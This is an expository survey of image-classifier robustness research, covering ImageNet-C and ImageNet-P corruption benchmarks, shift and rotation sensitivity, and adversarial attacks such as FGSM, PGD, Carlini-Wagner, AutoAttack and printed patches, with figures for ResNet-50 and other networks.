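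Taori's team tested 204 networks and found that most, including many designed to be robust, stayed close to the trend on ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet. The main exceptions had much more training data. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and several ResNet variants trained on a billion Instagram images had 1.5. More data did not always help, since a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points.

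Tests on neighbouring video frames show why both measures are necessary. The team compared accuracy on one frame with accuracy on the worst of the frames around it, which look nearly the same to people. On one of the two video sets, adversarially trained networks beat the trend by an average of 6.7 points. But adversarial training had also lowered their general accuracy. On the worst frames, adversarially trained ResNet-50s scored an average of 8.5 points lower than ResNet-50s without that training.

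Effective robustness also depends on the labels of both test sets, and the newer sets have errors too. Volkov's team looked at images on which two very different AI models agree with each other but not with the label. They estimate that at least 436 of the 10,000 labels in ImageNet-V2 are wrong, along with 433 of 7,500 in ImageNet-A and 436 of 18,574 in the part of ObjectNet they used. Some of these labels may be correct, since an image can show a second valid object and the new sets accept only one answer.

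Label errors can change whether models appear to fall above or below the trend. Guo examined ImageNet-Hard, a set of images that the image-text model CLIP had failed to classify in any of 324 crops. On the original labels, 22 image-text models were on average 3.7 points below the trend. With corrected labels for the whole set, some supplied by AI models, they were 2.1 points above it. On the half of the set that people had relabelled, the corrections moved the models from 12.5 to 8.4 points below the trend.

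## Tests with noise, blur, shifts and rotations

Newly collected photographs differ from the original ImageNet images in many ways, so a drop in accuracy is hard to trace to one cause. Other tests distort the validation images by a known amount. On ImageNet-C, the best-known of these tests, ResNet-50 correctly classifies only about 39% of the distorted images, compared with about 76% of the clean ones. Even moving an image by a single pixel sometimes changes the network's prediction.

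### ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C from 15 corruptions, which are distortions not designed to fool a particular network. Three add noise, four blur the image, four imitate snow, frost, fog and changes in daylight, and four are digital effects such as pixelation and JPEG compression. Each corruption has five severities, giving 75 distorted versions of every validation image. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions because the test is meant to measure a network's performance on distortions absent from its training data.

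Some corruptions are much harder than others. Averaged over the five severities, AlexNet misclassifies 92.3% of images with impulse noise (random wrong-coloured pixels) but only 56.5% of images with altered brightness. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide each network's errors by AlexNet's. If E_{s,c} is the error rate at severity s of corruption c, the corruption error is

CE_c = (E_{1,c} + … + E_{5,c}) / (the same sum for AlexNet).

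The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of a classifier's corruption errors over the 15 corruptions, usually given as a percentage. AlexNet's mCE is 100% by definition, and ResNet-50's is 76.7%.

A network can have a low mCE simply because it makes few errors on clean images. The relative corruption error therefore subtracts each network's clean error before dividing by AlexNet's result. Under glass blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass, ResNet-50 has an average error of about 73.5% and AlexNet 82.6%. Their clean errors are 23.9% and 43.5%, so the relative error is (73.5 − 23.9) / (82.6 − 43.5) = 1.27, close to the published 126%.

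| Corruption | AlexNet's average error | ResNet-50, corruption error | ResNet-50, relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6% | 80 | 104 |
| Glass blur | 82.6% | 89 | 126 |
| Fog | 81.9% | 66 | 79 |
| Brightness | 56.5% | 57 | 62 |
| Elastic stretching | 64.6% | 85 | 146 |
| JPEG compression | 60.7% | 77 | 132 |
| Mean of all 15 | 78.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |

A relative score of 105.0 means that ResNet-50 lost slightly more accuracy to corruption than AlexNet did. In unscaled terms, AlexNet falls from 56.5% on clean images to 21.1% on corrupted ones, a loss of 35.4 points, and ResNet-50 falls from 76.2% to 39.4%, a loss of 36.7 points, according to Zhang (2019) in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that corruption robustness had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet, and that the lower mCE mostly reflected better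 overall accuracy.

This conclusion depends on measuring the loss of accuracy by subtraction. Measuring it as a ratio shows that ResNet-50 keeps 52% of its clean accuracy and AlexNet only 37%, which looks like clear progress. Some other convolutional networks also did better by the subtractive measure. ResNeXt-50, which is only one point more accurate than ResNet-50 on clean images, has an mCE of 68.2 and a relative score of 88.6. DenseNet-121 is less accurate than ResNet-50 on clean images, yet its relative score is 92.8.

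### Flips between nearly identical frames

Hendrycks and Dietterich also released ImageNet-P, which measures whether a network's answer stays the same under very small changes. It turns each validation image into sequences of more than 30 frames, using ten kinds of change. In one sequence, the image slides sideways by one pixel per frame. The flip probability is the share of neighbouring frame pairs whose top-ranked class differs. For noise, each frame is compared with the clean first frame instead. The flip rate is a network's flip probability divided by AlexNet's, and ResNet-50's mean flip rate is 58.0%.

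Without the division, ResNet-50's prediction changes in 7.9% of comparisons on average. The rate is 14.0% for Gaussian noise, 11.3% for changes of scale and 4.9% for one-pixel shifts. At 4.9% per step, the prediction would change about 1.5 times over a 30-pixel shift.

The flip rate ignores the labels, so a network that always predicts the same wrong class gets a perfect score. Networks can also rank differently on flip rate than on ImageNet-C. VGG-19's mCE of 88.9 is much worse than ResNet-50's, but its predictions change slightly less often when an image shifts sideways.

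### Why a one-pixel shift matters

Shifting an image by one pixel can change a convolutional network's prediction, even though applying the same filters at every position and training on randomly placed crops should both make the network insensitive to small shifts. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, tested this on 1,000 validation images. They cut a random square out of each image, moved the square diagonally by one pixel and compared the network's two predictions. PyTorch's ResNet-50 changed its prediction for 6.1% of images, and the version from Keras, another software library, for 14%. When they shrank each image to about 100 pixels and placed it on a black background, the rates rose to 20% and 29%.

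Downsampling is part of the reason small shifts can change a classifier's output. ResNet-50 halves the height and width of its grid five times, so neighbouring positions in the last grid are 32 pixels apart in the image. Only shifts by a multiple of 32 pixels in both directions, or 1 in 1,024 of all whole-pixel shifts, match this spacing exactly. After any other shift, the layers sample different points.

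Zhang illustrates the problem with a row of eight numbers, 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1. Max pooling with a stride of 2 keeps the larger number in each pair, which gives 0 1 0 1. If the row moves by one place, the result is 1 1 1 1. The mean rises from 0.5 to 1, so the global average pooling at the end of ResNet-50 would not remove the difference.

Zhang's remedy comes from signal processing, where engineers blur a signal before sampling it more coarsely. The modified layer takes the maximum at every position, blurs the result and then discards every other value. In the example, the two outputs become 0.5 1 0.5 1 and 0.75 0.75 0.75 0.75, which have the same mean. Zhang retrained ResNet-50 with such layers and compared its predictions on pairs of randomly shifted crops. The share of pairs with matching predictions rose from 89.2% to 91.3%, and clean accuracy rose from 76.2% to 77.0%. The mCE fell from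 76.4 to 73.4, although the training did not imitate the corruptions.

Blurring only partly fixes the problem because the ReLUs that follow can undo its effect. Azulay and Weiss give an example in which blurring and sampling turn a signal into 0 4 4 0, and the same signal shifted by one place into 1 6 1 0. Both add up to 8. If the next step sets values of 5 or less to zero, the sums become 0 and 6. In their tests, blurred networks still changed their answers for about 15% of the shrunken images.

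Training on shifted crops does not eliminate a network's sensitivity to small shifts. Azulay and Weiss found that one-pixel shifts almost never changed the prediction for images that closely resembled training photographs, such as a centred close-up of a dog's face, but changed it nearly 30% of the time for the least typical images. Training had apparently made the networks insensitive to shifts mainly in images framed the way photographers usually frame them.

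Some later networks are less sensitive to small shifts, but are still affected by them. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested whether any one-pixel shift of an image changed a network's answer. At least one did for 13.6% of images with ResNet-50, 5.7% with the large version of ConvNeXt, and 6.6% with DINOv2, a vision transformer pre-trained without labels on a very large image collection. OpenCLIP, an image-text model trained on about two billion images, did slightly worse than ResNet-50, at 14.6%.

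Shifman and Weiss also propose a fix that needs no retraining. Their program scores every crop of the image by a fixed rule and sends only the highest-scoring crop to the network. An image and its shifted copy have nearly all their crops in common, so the program usually picks the same crop from both. This reduced DINOv2's failure rate from 6.6% to 1.3% and lowered its accuracy by about 1.5 points.

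### Rotations and larger shifts

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet images rotated by up to 30 degrees and shifted by up to 24 pixels in each direction, roughly a tenth of the image. They tried random combinations of rotation and shift, and also searched 775 combinations per image for any that caused an error.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Clean | Random combination | Worst of 775 |
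|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| With random rotations and shifts | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
| On the worst of ten random rotations and shifts | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

Random rotations and shifts lowered the standard network's accuracy by 12.6 points, and the worst combination more than halved it. Harmful combinations were easy to find, since trying just ten random ones and keeping the worst lowered accuracy to 47.8%. In the worst case, rotation alone reduced accuracy to 45.0% and shifts alone reduced it to 60.4%. Worst-case accuracy was even lower, at 15.4%, when black borders kept the whole photograph in view, so cropping at the edges does not explain the drop.

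Adding random rotations and shifts to the training images barely improved worst-case accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by ten percentage points. A much better method was to try ten combinations of rotation and shift on each training image and train on the one with the highest loss. Pixel-based perturbation budgets do not cover such changes well, because a slight rotation can look harmless to a person and still alter many colour values by far more than 4/255.

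### Training on distorted images

Training on noisy images can protect a network against one type of noise but not another. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained versions of ResNet-50 from scratch to sort distorted images into 16 broad classes, such as dog, car and chair. Each network became very good at classifying images with the distortion it was trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, scored at chance level (6.25%) on uniform noise, which adds a random amount to each pixel. Training on uniform noise did not protect against salt-and-pepper noise either.

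In other experiments, training on one kind of noise did protect against others. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, trained ResNet-18s on five broad animal classes. With standard training, the network kept 79 to 87% of its clean accuracy under Gaussian, salt-and-pepper and speckle noise. After training on any one of these, it kept at least 96% under all three. The results may disagree because the distortions differed in strength. Geirhos and his co-workers added uniform noise to grey images whose contrast they had already cut to 30%, while the noise in the animal experiment reduced the accuracy of a network with standard training by only about a fifth.

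Training a network on one kind of corruption protects it less well against other kinds. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, trained Inception v3, a convolutional network descended from GoogLeNet, on images with Gaussian noise. Its accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 40.3% to 67.5% for Gaussian noise and from 38.0% to 66.4% for impulse noise, but fell from 60.0% to 54.0% for fog and from 45.2% to 39.0% for changed contrast.

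Even the gain on Gaussian noise partly depended on the file format. The published ImageNet-C files are lightly compressed JPEGs, and the noise-trained network scored 40.3% on them, compared with 67.5% on images with the noise added directly. At the highest severity, compression reduced its accuracy from 57% to 10%, although people can hardly see the difference. The network had probably adapted to the exact pixel pattern of uncompressed noise.

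Later methods vary the training images more broadly instead of imitating one corruption. AugMix applies several chains of simple changes to each image and mixes the results. Another method repaints training images in the style of paintings, so that surface texture is a less reliable clue. Training on both these and the original images reduced ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 69.3. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) compares its own method with AugMix, Mixup, CutMix and several newer ones. It also tests on a second set of corruptions, chosen to differ from the 15 in the standard test, because a method may happen to suit those 15.

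### ImageNet-C scores in 2026

According to *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026), ImageNet-C remains a standard test, and fine-tuning a model pre-trained on a large dataset can improve robustness substantially. In *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026), CLIP averages 25.7% accuracy over ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions, with 13.0% under Gaussian noise and 55.0% under altered brightness. A method that adapts the model during the test raises the average to 26.3%. These figures are not comparable with ResNet-50's 39%, because CLIP matches images to class names without training on ImageNet's labels.

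Differences in the test also make current scores hard to compare. *CORE-STACK+* (2026), a method for combining several models, reports an mCE 4.2 points lower than an ordinary ensemble's, but it counts 19 corruptions, including four that Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied for tuning rather than the final score. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out the highest severity because the distortion often hides the object. Some of the errors in older averages are therefore on images that people might not recognise either.

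### From errors in noise to the nearest error

Ford's team used a network's error rate in random noise to estimate how close the nearest misclassified image is. Suppose a network misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies of an image, made by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every colour value on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose also that the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat and lies at a distance d from the clean image. The network then misclassifies a noisy copy only if the noise moves it more than d in the direction of the boundary.

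The part of the noise that points straight at the boundary is a single random number with a standard deviation of 0.1, however many colour values the image has. A normally distributed number exceeds 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time, so d = 2.33 × 0.1, or about 0.23. In general, for noise of standard deviation σ and an error rate μ,

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function.

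The noise is far longer than 0.23 because every colour value adds to its Euclidean length. For ResNet-50's input, that length is about 0.1 × √150,528, or 39, so the nearest error is about 170 times closer than a typical noisy copy. Spread evenly over the image, a perturbation of length 0.23 changes each colour value by only 0.15 of a brightness level. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the noise has length 5.5 and the ratio is only about 24. On this account, adversarial examples follow from ordinary errors in noise and the large number of input values, without any strange boundary.

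The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the boundary is flat. If the boundary were instead a sphere centred on the clean image, the same 1% error rate would put the nearest error about 39 away, not 0.23. A thin spike of wrong answers could also reach almost to the clean image and hardly affect the error rate in noise. Without assuming flatness, Ford's team can prove the weaker result that if 1% of the noisy copies are wrong, at least half of all noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error. This does not guarantee an error near the clean image.

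The team tested the assumption by using a gradient attack to search for nearby errors. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and for Inception v3 on ImageNet, most distances were close to the prediction, though single images can deviate a lot. For a picture of a panda, the network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies "miniature poodle", which implied a poodle error at a distance of 0.246. The attack found one at 0.189 and an error of a different class at only 0.024.

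### Random changes and worst-case changes

If errors in noise and adversarial examples have the same cause, protection against one should help with the other. Ford's team found that adversarial training made a CIFAR-10 network more accurate on images with Gaussian noise, and that training on noise gave some protection against attacks. But the adversarially trained network scored only 55.3% under the most severe contrast change, compared with 85.7% for a network with standard training.

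Laugros and his co-authors considered a wider range of changes, including rotations, partly hidden objects and altered colours, and concluded that adversarial robustness and robustness to common distortions are independent. The rotation experiments are consistent with this. Adversarial training against pixel changes raised a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under the worst rotation and shift only from 2.8% to 6.0%, and lowered that accuracy from 26.0% to 1.2% for a handwritten-digit classifier.

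These results are compatible with the noise calculation, which concerns only random changes to separate colour values. Fog, low contrast and rotation change many colour values together, so errors under them need not indicate how small a pixel change can cause an error. A defence that fails against attacks can also still make a network's answers steadier under other image changes. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a ResNet-50 trained with adversarial logit pairing, a defence that other researchers had already defeated. On a smaller version of ImageNet-P, this network changed its answers 41% less often than the same network without the defence.

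## Adversarial attacks that search for the worst small change

An adversarial attack searches the changes within a set limit for one that makes a particular network misclassify an image. Noise, fog and one-pixel shifts also lower ResNet-50's accuracy, but they are not designed to fool it. A standard ResNet-50 correctly classifies 76.52% of unmodified test images, which is its clean accuracy. When an attack may change each colour value by at most 4/255, the network's robust accuracy, the share of test images it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried, is 0%.

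Researchers describe an attack by its threat model, which states what the attacker knows, which changes the attacker may make and what counts as success. A white-box attacker knows the architecture and all the weights and can therefore compute gradients, while a black-box attacker lacks this knowledge. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs a chosen wrong class, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class.

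### The first adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, were the first to fool deep image classifiers with changes that people cannot see. They attacked AlexNet and several small networks that classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. For an image x and a chosen wrong class t, they looked for the smallest perturbation r, measured by Euclidean norm, that makes the network classify x + r as t. Every value of x + r had to stay between 0 and 1 so that the result was still an image.

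This problem is hard to solve directly because the label either switches or does not, which gives an optimiser no hint of whether it is getting closer. Szegedy's team therefore solved an easier problem:

minimise c‖r‖² + loss(x + r, t).

The loss is the cross-entropy for the target class t, which falls smoothly as the network gives t a higher probability. The constant c sets the penalty on large perturbations. If c is too high, the attack barely changes the image and fails, and if c is too low, it succeeds with an unnecessarily large change. The team tried different values of c and kept the smallest perturbation that worked. They used the optimiser L-BFGS, which estimates a function's curvature from successive gradients.

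Over 64 ImageNet images, the average distortion needed to make AlexNet misclassify an image was 0.0065. Distortion here is the root mean square change per colour value on a scale from 0 to 1, so 0.0065 is about 1.7 of 255 brightness levels. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) reproduces an example in which AlexNet labels a picture of a dog "ostrich".

The researchers were more surprised that these images also fooled other networks, an effect now known as transfer. To test it, they split the MNIST training images in half and trained networks on each half. A network trained on the second half misclassified 5.9% of the digits altered to fool a network trained on the first. When the researchers enlarged the perturbations to a root mean square of 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, while random noise of that size caused errors on less than 3% of digits. The experiment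 showed that adversarial examples do not depend only on the weights of one network, but these networks were small and had no convolutions, so the percentages are weak evidence about ResNet-50.

### The linear argument

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave too much like linear functions of a very large number of inputs. Many researchers had at first blamed the networks' extreme non-linearity, which might leave small pockets of wrong answers between the training images.

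Suppose that the correct class's lead over some wrong class is a weighted sum of the n colour values in an image, w_1x_1 + … + w_nx_n. An attacker with a maximum-norm budget of ε can move every value by ε in whichever direction lowers the lead. Each value then contributes ε times the size of its weight. If the weights have an average size of m, the lead falls by

ε × (|w_1| + … + |w_n|) = εmn.

ResNet-50's input has 150,528 values. With an average weight size of 0.01 and a budget of 4/255, the lead falls by (4/255) × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 23.6.

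Now suppose that every value still changes by 4/255, but in a random direction. About half of the contributions raise the lead and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. If all the weights have the same size, the standard deviation of the total is

εm√n = (4/255) × 0.01 × √150,528 ≈ 0.06.

A network can tolerate random noise and still fail under attack because a change aligned with the weights shifts the score √150,528, or about 388, times as much as a typical random change of the same norm. A lead of 5 points would survive practically any such random change, because 5 points is more than 80 standard deviations of the resulting shift in score. An attacker could overturn the same lead by changing each input value by less than one brightness level.

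The numbers are only an illustration, since ResNet-50 is not a weighted sum and 0.01 is an assumed weight size. But the effect of dimension is real, and Ford relies on the same geometry when using errors in noise to calculate how close the nearest error is. The effect also suggests that training on random noise should not help much against an attack. Goodfellow's team tried such training on MNIST with a maxout network, whose units output the largest of several weighted sums. The network misclassified 89.4% of attacked digits after ordinary training, and 86.2% or 90.4% after training with noise, depending on the kind of noise.

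### The fast gradient sign method

The linear argument leads to an attack that needs only one gradient. For a small perturbation η, the network's loss J changes by approximately the sum of each η_i times the corresponding gradient g_i. Under a maximum-norm budget, the attacker can increase this sum most by giving every η_i the full size ε and the same sign as g_i. The attacked image is therefore

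x′ = x + ε sign(∇_x J(x, y)),

where y is the correct class. This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. If the gradients for three colour values are 0.2, −0.001 and 0.05, the first and third rise by ε and the second falls by ε. The second gradient is tiny, but that value still receives a full step because the budget limits each value separately.

In the best-known example, GoogLeNet labels a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After FGSM changes each pixel value by at most 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step in an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's rescaling, the network labels it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. On CIFAR-10, the attack made a convolutional maxout network misclassify 87.15% of images, with an average probability of 96.6% assigned to the wrong labels. Those changes were much larger than in the panda example, at up to 0.1 on images rescaled to a standard deviation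 of about 0.5.

Simple linear classifiers are vulnerable too, which counts against the older explanation. Goodfellow's team trained logistic regression, which converts a single weighted sum into a probability, to tell threes from sevens. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% under FGSM with a budget of 0.25. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) gives some direct evidence that deep networks are also nearly linear between an original image and its adversarial version. For 1,000 MNIST and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the target class's score rose almost linearly along the straight line from one to the other, with a correlation above 0.9.

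The linear argument cannot be the full explanation. If the loss were exactly linear, a single step would already be the best possible attack, but in practice attacks that take many small steps and recompute the gradient each time are much stronger. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) raise this objection in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* and favour an explanation based on the enormous range of images that a network confidently assigns to each class. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, found adversarial perturbations that point partly against the gradient at the original image. The linear argument explains why many tiny changes can add up to a large one, but it is less useful for finding the worst combination.

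### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the FGSM step with a smaller step size α. Under a maximum-norm budget of ε, the version that Mądry's team used works as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every colour value.
3. Move each value by α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
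4. Return any value that is now more than ε from the original to the edge of the budget, and any value below 0 or above 1 to the valid range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of steps, or until the network errs. If it never does, try again from another random point.

Step 4, the projection, keeps each colour value within the budget. For example, a pixel might have a colour value of 100, with a budget of 4 levels and a step size of 1. If the random start puts the value at 102 and the gradient stays positive, it moves to 103 and then 104, where the projection holds it. If the gradient changes sign because other values have moved, it can come back down. FGSM cannot make this correction because it takes only one step.

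The loss has many local maxima, so PGD could easily miss one with a much higher loss than the one it finds. Mądry's team checked this by starting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs found very different perturbations, but their final losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. The team conjectured that no other attack based only on gradients would find much higher losses. This result made PGD the usual test for years. The experiment cannot rule out a rare, higher maximum that all 100,000 runs missed.

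### The Carlini–Wagner attack

FGSM and PGD look for an error within a fixed budget. Like the original L-BFGS attack, the Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen class, but it uses a better objective. Its Euclidean version solves

minimise ‖δ‖² + c × f(x + δ),

where f is the highest score among the other classes minus the score of the target class, or zero if the target is already ahead. The attack therefore has only to close the gap between two scores. An optional setting makes it continue until the target leads by a chosen margin, which produces more confident errors.

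Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions of the objective f, and the best needed about a third as much distortion as the worst. Versions based on softmax probabilities are hard to optimise because those probabilities hardly change under small changes to the image when the network is very confident. For one such version, the average gradient was about one millionth at the original image and one half near the adversarial one, so no single value of c suited the whole search. The scores before the softmax change much more evenly.

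The attack keeps colour values between 0 and 1 by writing each as (tanh(w) + 1)/2 and searching over w, which can be any number. In the tests that compared the objectives, it ran 10,000 gradient steps for each of 20 values of c, a total of 200,000 gradient computations per image, compared with one for FGSM. The resulting perturbations can be so small that rounding to whole brightness levels undoes them, so the attack then adjusts single values in the rounded image until the network misclassifies it again. In an extreme case on ImageNet, it changed Inception v3's classification by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

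### AutoAttack and the result for ResNet-50

PGD can fail because of a badly chosen step size, and a failed attack makes a network look more robust than it is. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein designed AutoAttack to remove such choices. As *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) describes, it runs four attacks with fixed settings:

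- APGD-CE is a form of PGD that raises the cross-entropy loss and adjusts its own step size according to its progress.
- Targeted APGD-DLR uses the same search with a loss built from differences between scores. The loss divides one difference by another, so a network cannot weaken the attack merely by making all its scores larger or smaller. The attack tries nine wrong classes in turn.
- Targeted FAB looks for the smallest successful perturbation. It treats the boundary between the correct class and a wrong one as flat, steps towards it, and recalculates. It also tries nine wrong classes.
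- Square Attack uses no gradients. It changes random square regions of the image and keeps a change if the network's scores move closer to an error, with a limit of 5,000 queries.

AutoAttack combines four attacks, and an image counts as robustly classified only if all four fail. Combining them helps because two attacks with similar success rates may succeed on different images. AutoAttack is the standard test on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of more than 120 models. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, reports that almost all the robust accuracies originally published by the defences' developers fell when the models were tested with AutoAttack.

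Salvatore and colleagues report that a ResNet-50 with standard training has a leaderboard accuracy of 76.52% on clean images and 0% under attack. The leaderboard limits changes to ImageNet images to 4/255 in the maximum norm. With a limit of 8/255, the accuracy of a standard Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 falls from 94.78% to 0%.

Robust accuracy is normally an upper bound, since a better attack might cause more errors. A figure of 0% is exact, because the attacks have already produced an error on every image. It means that for every photograph ResNet-50 classified correctly, an attacker with access to the weights can find a change of up to 4/255 that causes a misclassification. The result does not show that most changes of that size would do so.

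### Stronger attacks on better-defended networks

A standard ResNet-50 already scores zero under attack, so stronger attacks matter mainly for networks trained to resist them. On these networks, PGD sometimes raises the loss without causing an error. Liu, Hu and colleagues (*SDM*, 2026) call the resulting images "high-loss non-adversarial examples" and illustrate them with two altered versions of a CIFAR-10 image.

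A higher cross-entropy loss does not always mean a more successful attack. In one example, the correct class has a probability of 30.25% and the strongest wrong class 20.24%. The loss is −log 0.3025, or 1.196, but the network's answer is still right. In another, the correct class has 34.74% and a wrong class 57.45%, so the attack succeeds even though the loss is only 1.057. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class, so PGD may spread the remaining probability over many classes without making any of them more probable than the correct one.

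Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM) first lowers the probability of the correct class, then widens the gap between it and the strongest wrong class. Each later stage lowers the probability of another competing class, which leaves more for the strongest wrong class. Liu's team compared SDM with earlier attacks on ResNet-34 models trained with PGD examples or with MART, a variation of that training. The maximum-norm budget was 8/255. The table gives the percentage of images on which each attack succeeded.

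| Attack | CIFAR-10, PGD training | CIFAR-10, MART | Mini-ImageNet, PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 56.55 | 48.47 | 78.34 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 56.28 | 53.70 | 80.47 |
| APGD | 57.28 | 49.37 | 79.15 |
| SDM | 58.79 | 54.43 | 83.03 |

The measured gap between two defences can depend on the attack. MART appears to protect about 8 percentage points more CIFAR-10 images than ordinary PGD training when the attack is PGD, but about 4 points more when the attack is SDM. PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack also fail on different images. On the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, each attack succeeded on some images where the other failed, amounting to between 1.5% and 2% of the dataset.

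Liu's team describe SDM as the strongest of these attacks at every budget they tried, but their figures include exceptions. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 16/255, for example, APGD succeeds on 92.93% of images and SDM on 92.63%. SDM performs about as well as the full AutoAttack, and combining the two gives a stronger test than either alone. SDM's division into cycles, stages and steps was chosen by trial and error, so it may need new settings for other networks.

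### Other budgets

The maximum norm allows a small change to every pixel, while other norms limit the attacker differently. The L0 norm counts the changed pixels, regardless of how much each one changes. The L1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, so an attacker can make a few large changes or many small ones within the same limit. Carlini and Wagner's was the first published L0 attack that could make a classifier assign ImageNet images to a wrong class chosen by the attacker.

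L1 attacks usually concentrate their changes on relatively few colour values. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested whether this concentration is necessary. They let white-box attacks change the colour values of each ImageNet image by a total of 20, where changing one value from its minimum to its maximum counts as 1. An L1 version of APGD fooled a standard ResNet-50 on 89.03% of the images the model had classified correctly.

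The team then added a second limit of 4/255 on the change to any colour value, and the attack still succeeded on 84.99% of images. Under both limits, the attacker can change at most 1,275 of the 150,528 values by the full 4 levels, or change more values by smaller amounts with the same total. ResNet-50's weakness under the maximum norm therefore does not depend on changing the whole image by the full amount.

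The attack's success against other networks depended on large changes to different degrees, varying most among networks with adversarial training. For a vision transformer, its success rate rose from 63.50% to 67.25% when the team added the limit of 4/255. A tighter limit only rules out possible changes, so the original search must have missed some successful ones. Reducing large changes to fit the limit after the search, instead of applying the limit throughout, lowered the success rate by as much as 88 percentage points.

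### Attacks without access to the weights

An attacker who cannot compute a network's gradients can make adversarial examples on another network and rely on them to transfer to the target. Goodfellow's team tested this with twelve maxout networks that differed only in their random choices during training. The networks' combined prediction on MNIST had an error rate of 91.1% when the team attacked all twelve together, and still 87.9% when they attacked only one.

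Goodfellow and colleagues attributed transfer to networks learning similar functions. If several networks behave roughly like the same linear classifier, one perturbation can push them all in the same direction. The team tested a simple linear classifier on digits that had fooled a deep maxout network. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. A third network, much less linear because its units respond only near a learned template, agreed with the maxout network in 54.3% of such cases. The comparison supports the linear account but leaves some shared errors unexplained.

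Transferred examples are usually less effective than a direct attack. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 64% of transferred examples correctly, and 46% of examples made using its own gradients. Transfer also depends on the network used to make the examples, including how its gradients pass through the skip connections. An attacker who can submit images to the target can use its predictions as labels to train a substitute network, then attack the substitute using gradients.

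Query-based attacks submit many slightly changed images directly to the target model and use the returned scores to choose the next change. Some need only the top label. Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues tested Square Attack on its own before it became part of AutoAttack. With a maximum-norm budget of 0.05, or about 13 brightness levels, it fooled a standard ResNet-50 on nearly every ImageNet image, after an average of 73 queries. The budget was about three times the leaderboard's, so the result is not directly comparable with the score of 0% at 4/255. But it shows that hiding the weights offers little protection if an attacker can see the scores and make enough queries.

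### One perturbation for many images

The attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for each photograph. In 2016 Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed that a single pattern can fool a network on most images. Their method goes through a set of training photographs and adds the current pattern to each. If the pattern does not change the network's answer, the method finds the smallest extra change that does, adds it to the pattern, and shrinks the result back to the budget.

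A single universal perturbation, added to every image and limited to a change of 10 brightness levels, changed ResNet-152's prediction for 84% of ImageNet's validation images, none of which had been used to make it. The attacker needs the network's gradients and a collection of photographs in advance, but does not need to see the image under attack. Finding one perturbation that works on many images is harder than finding a separate one for each image, but the limit here was also larger, at two and a half times 4/255. The result fits Goodfellow's view that the direction of a perturbation matters more than the image it is added to.

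### Printed patches and objects

All these attacks directly change the pixel values that the network receives. Someone who wants to fool a camera can usually change only the scene in front of it, and the resulting image also varies with angle, distance, lighting and colour. A pattern that works at one exact position can easily fail when it moves. Attackers therefore simulate many views during the search and choose the pattern that works best on average.

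Tom Brown and colleagues used this approach in 2017 to make a printed sticker. They photographed a banana on a table, and VGG-16 labelled the picture "banana" with 97% confidence. When they placed the sticker beside the banana, the label became "toaster" with 99% confidence. People can plainly see the sticker, but they can still see the banana too. The attack limits the sticker's area but not its colours, so the change is not small in the maximum norm. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels would cover about 5% of ResNet-50's input.

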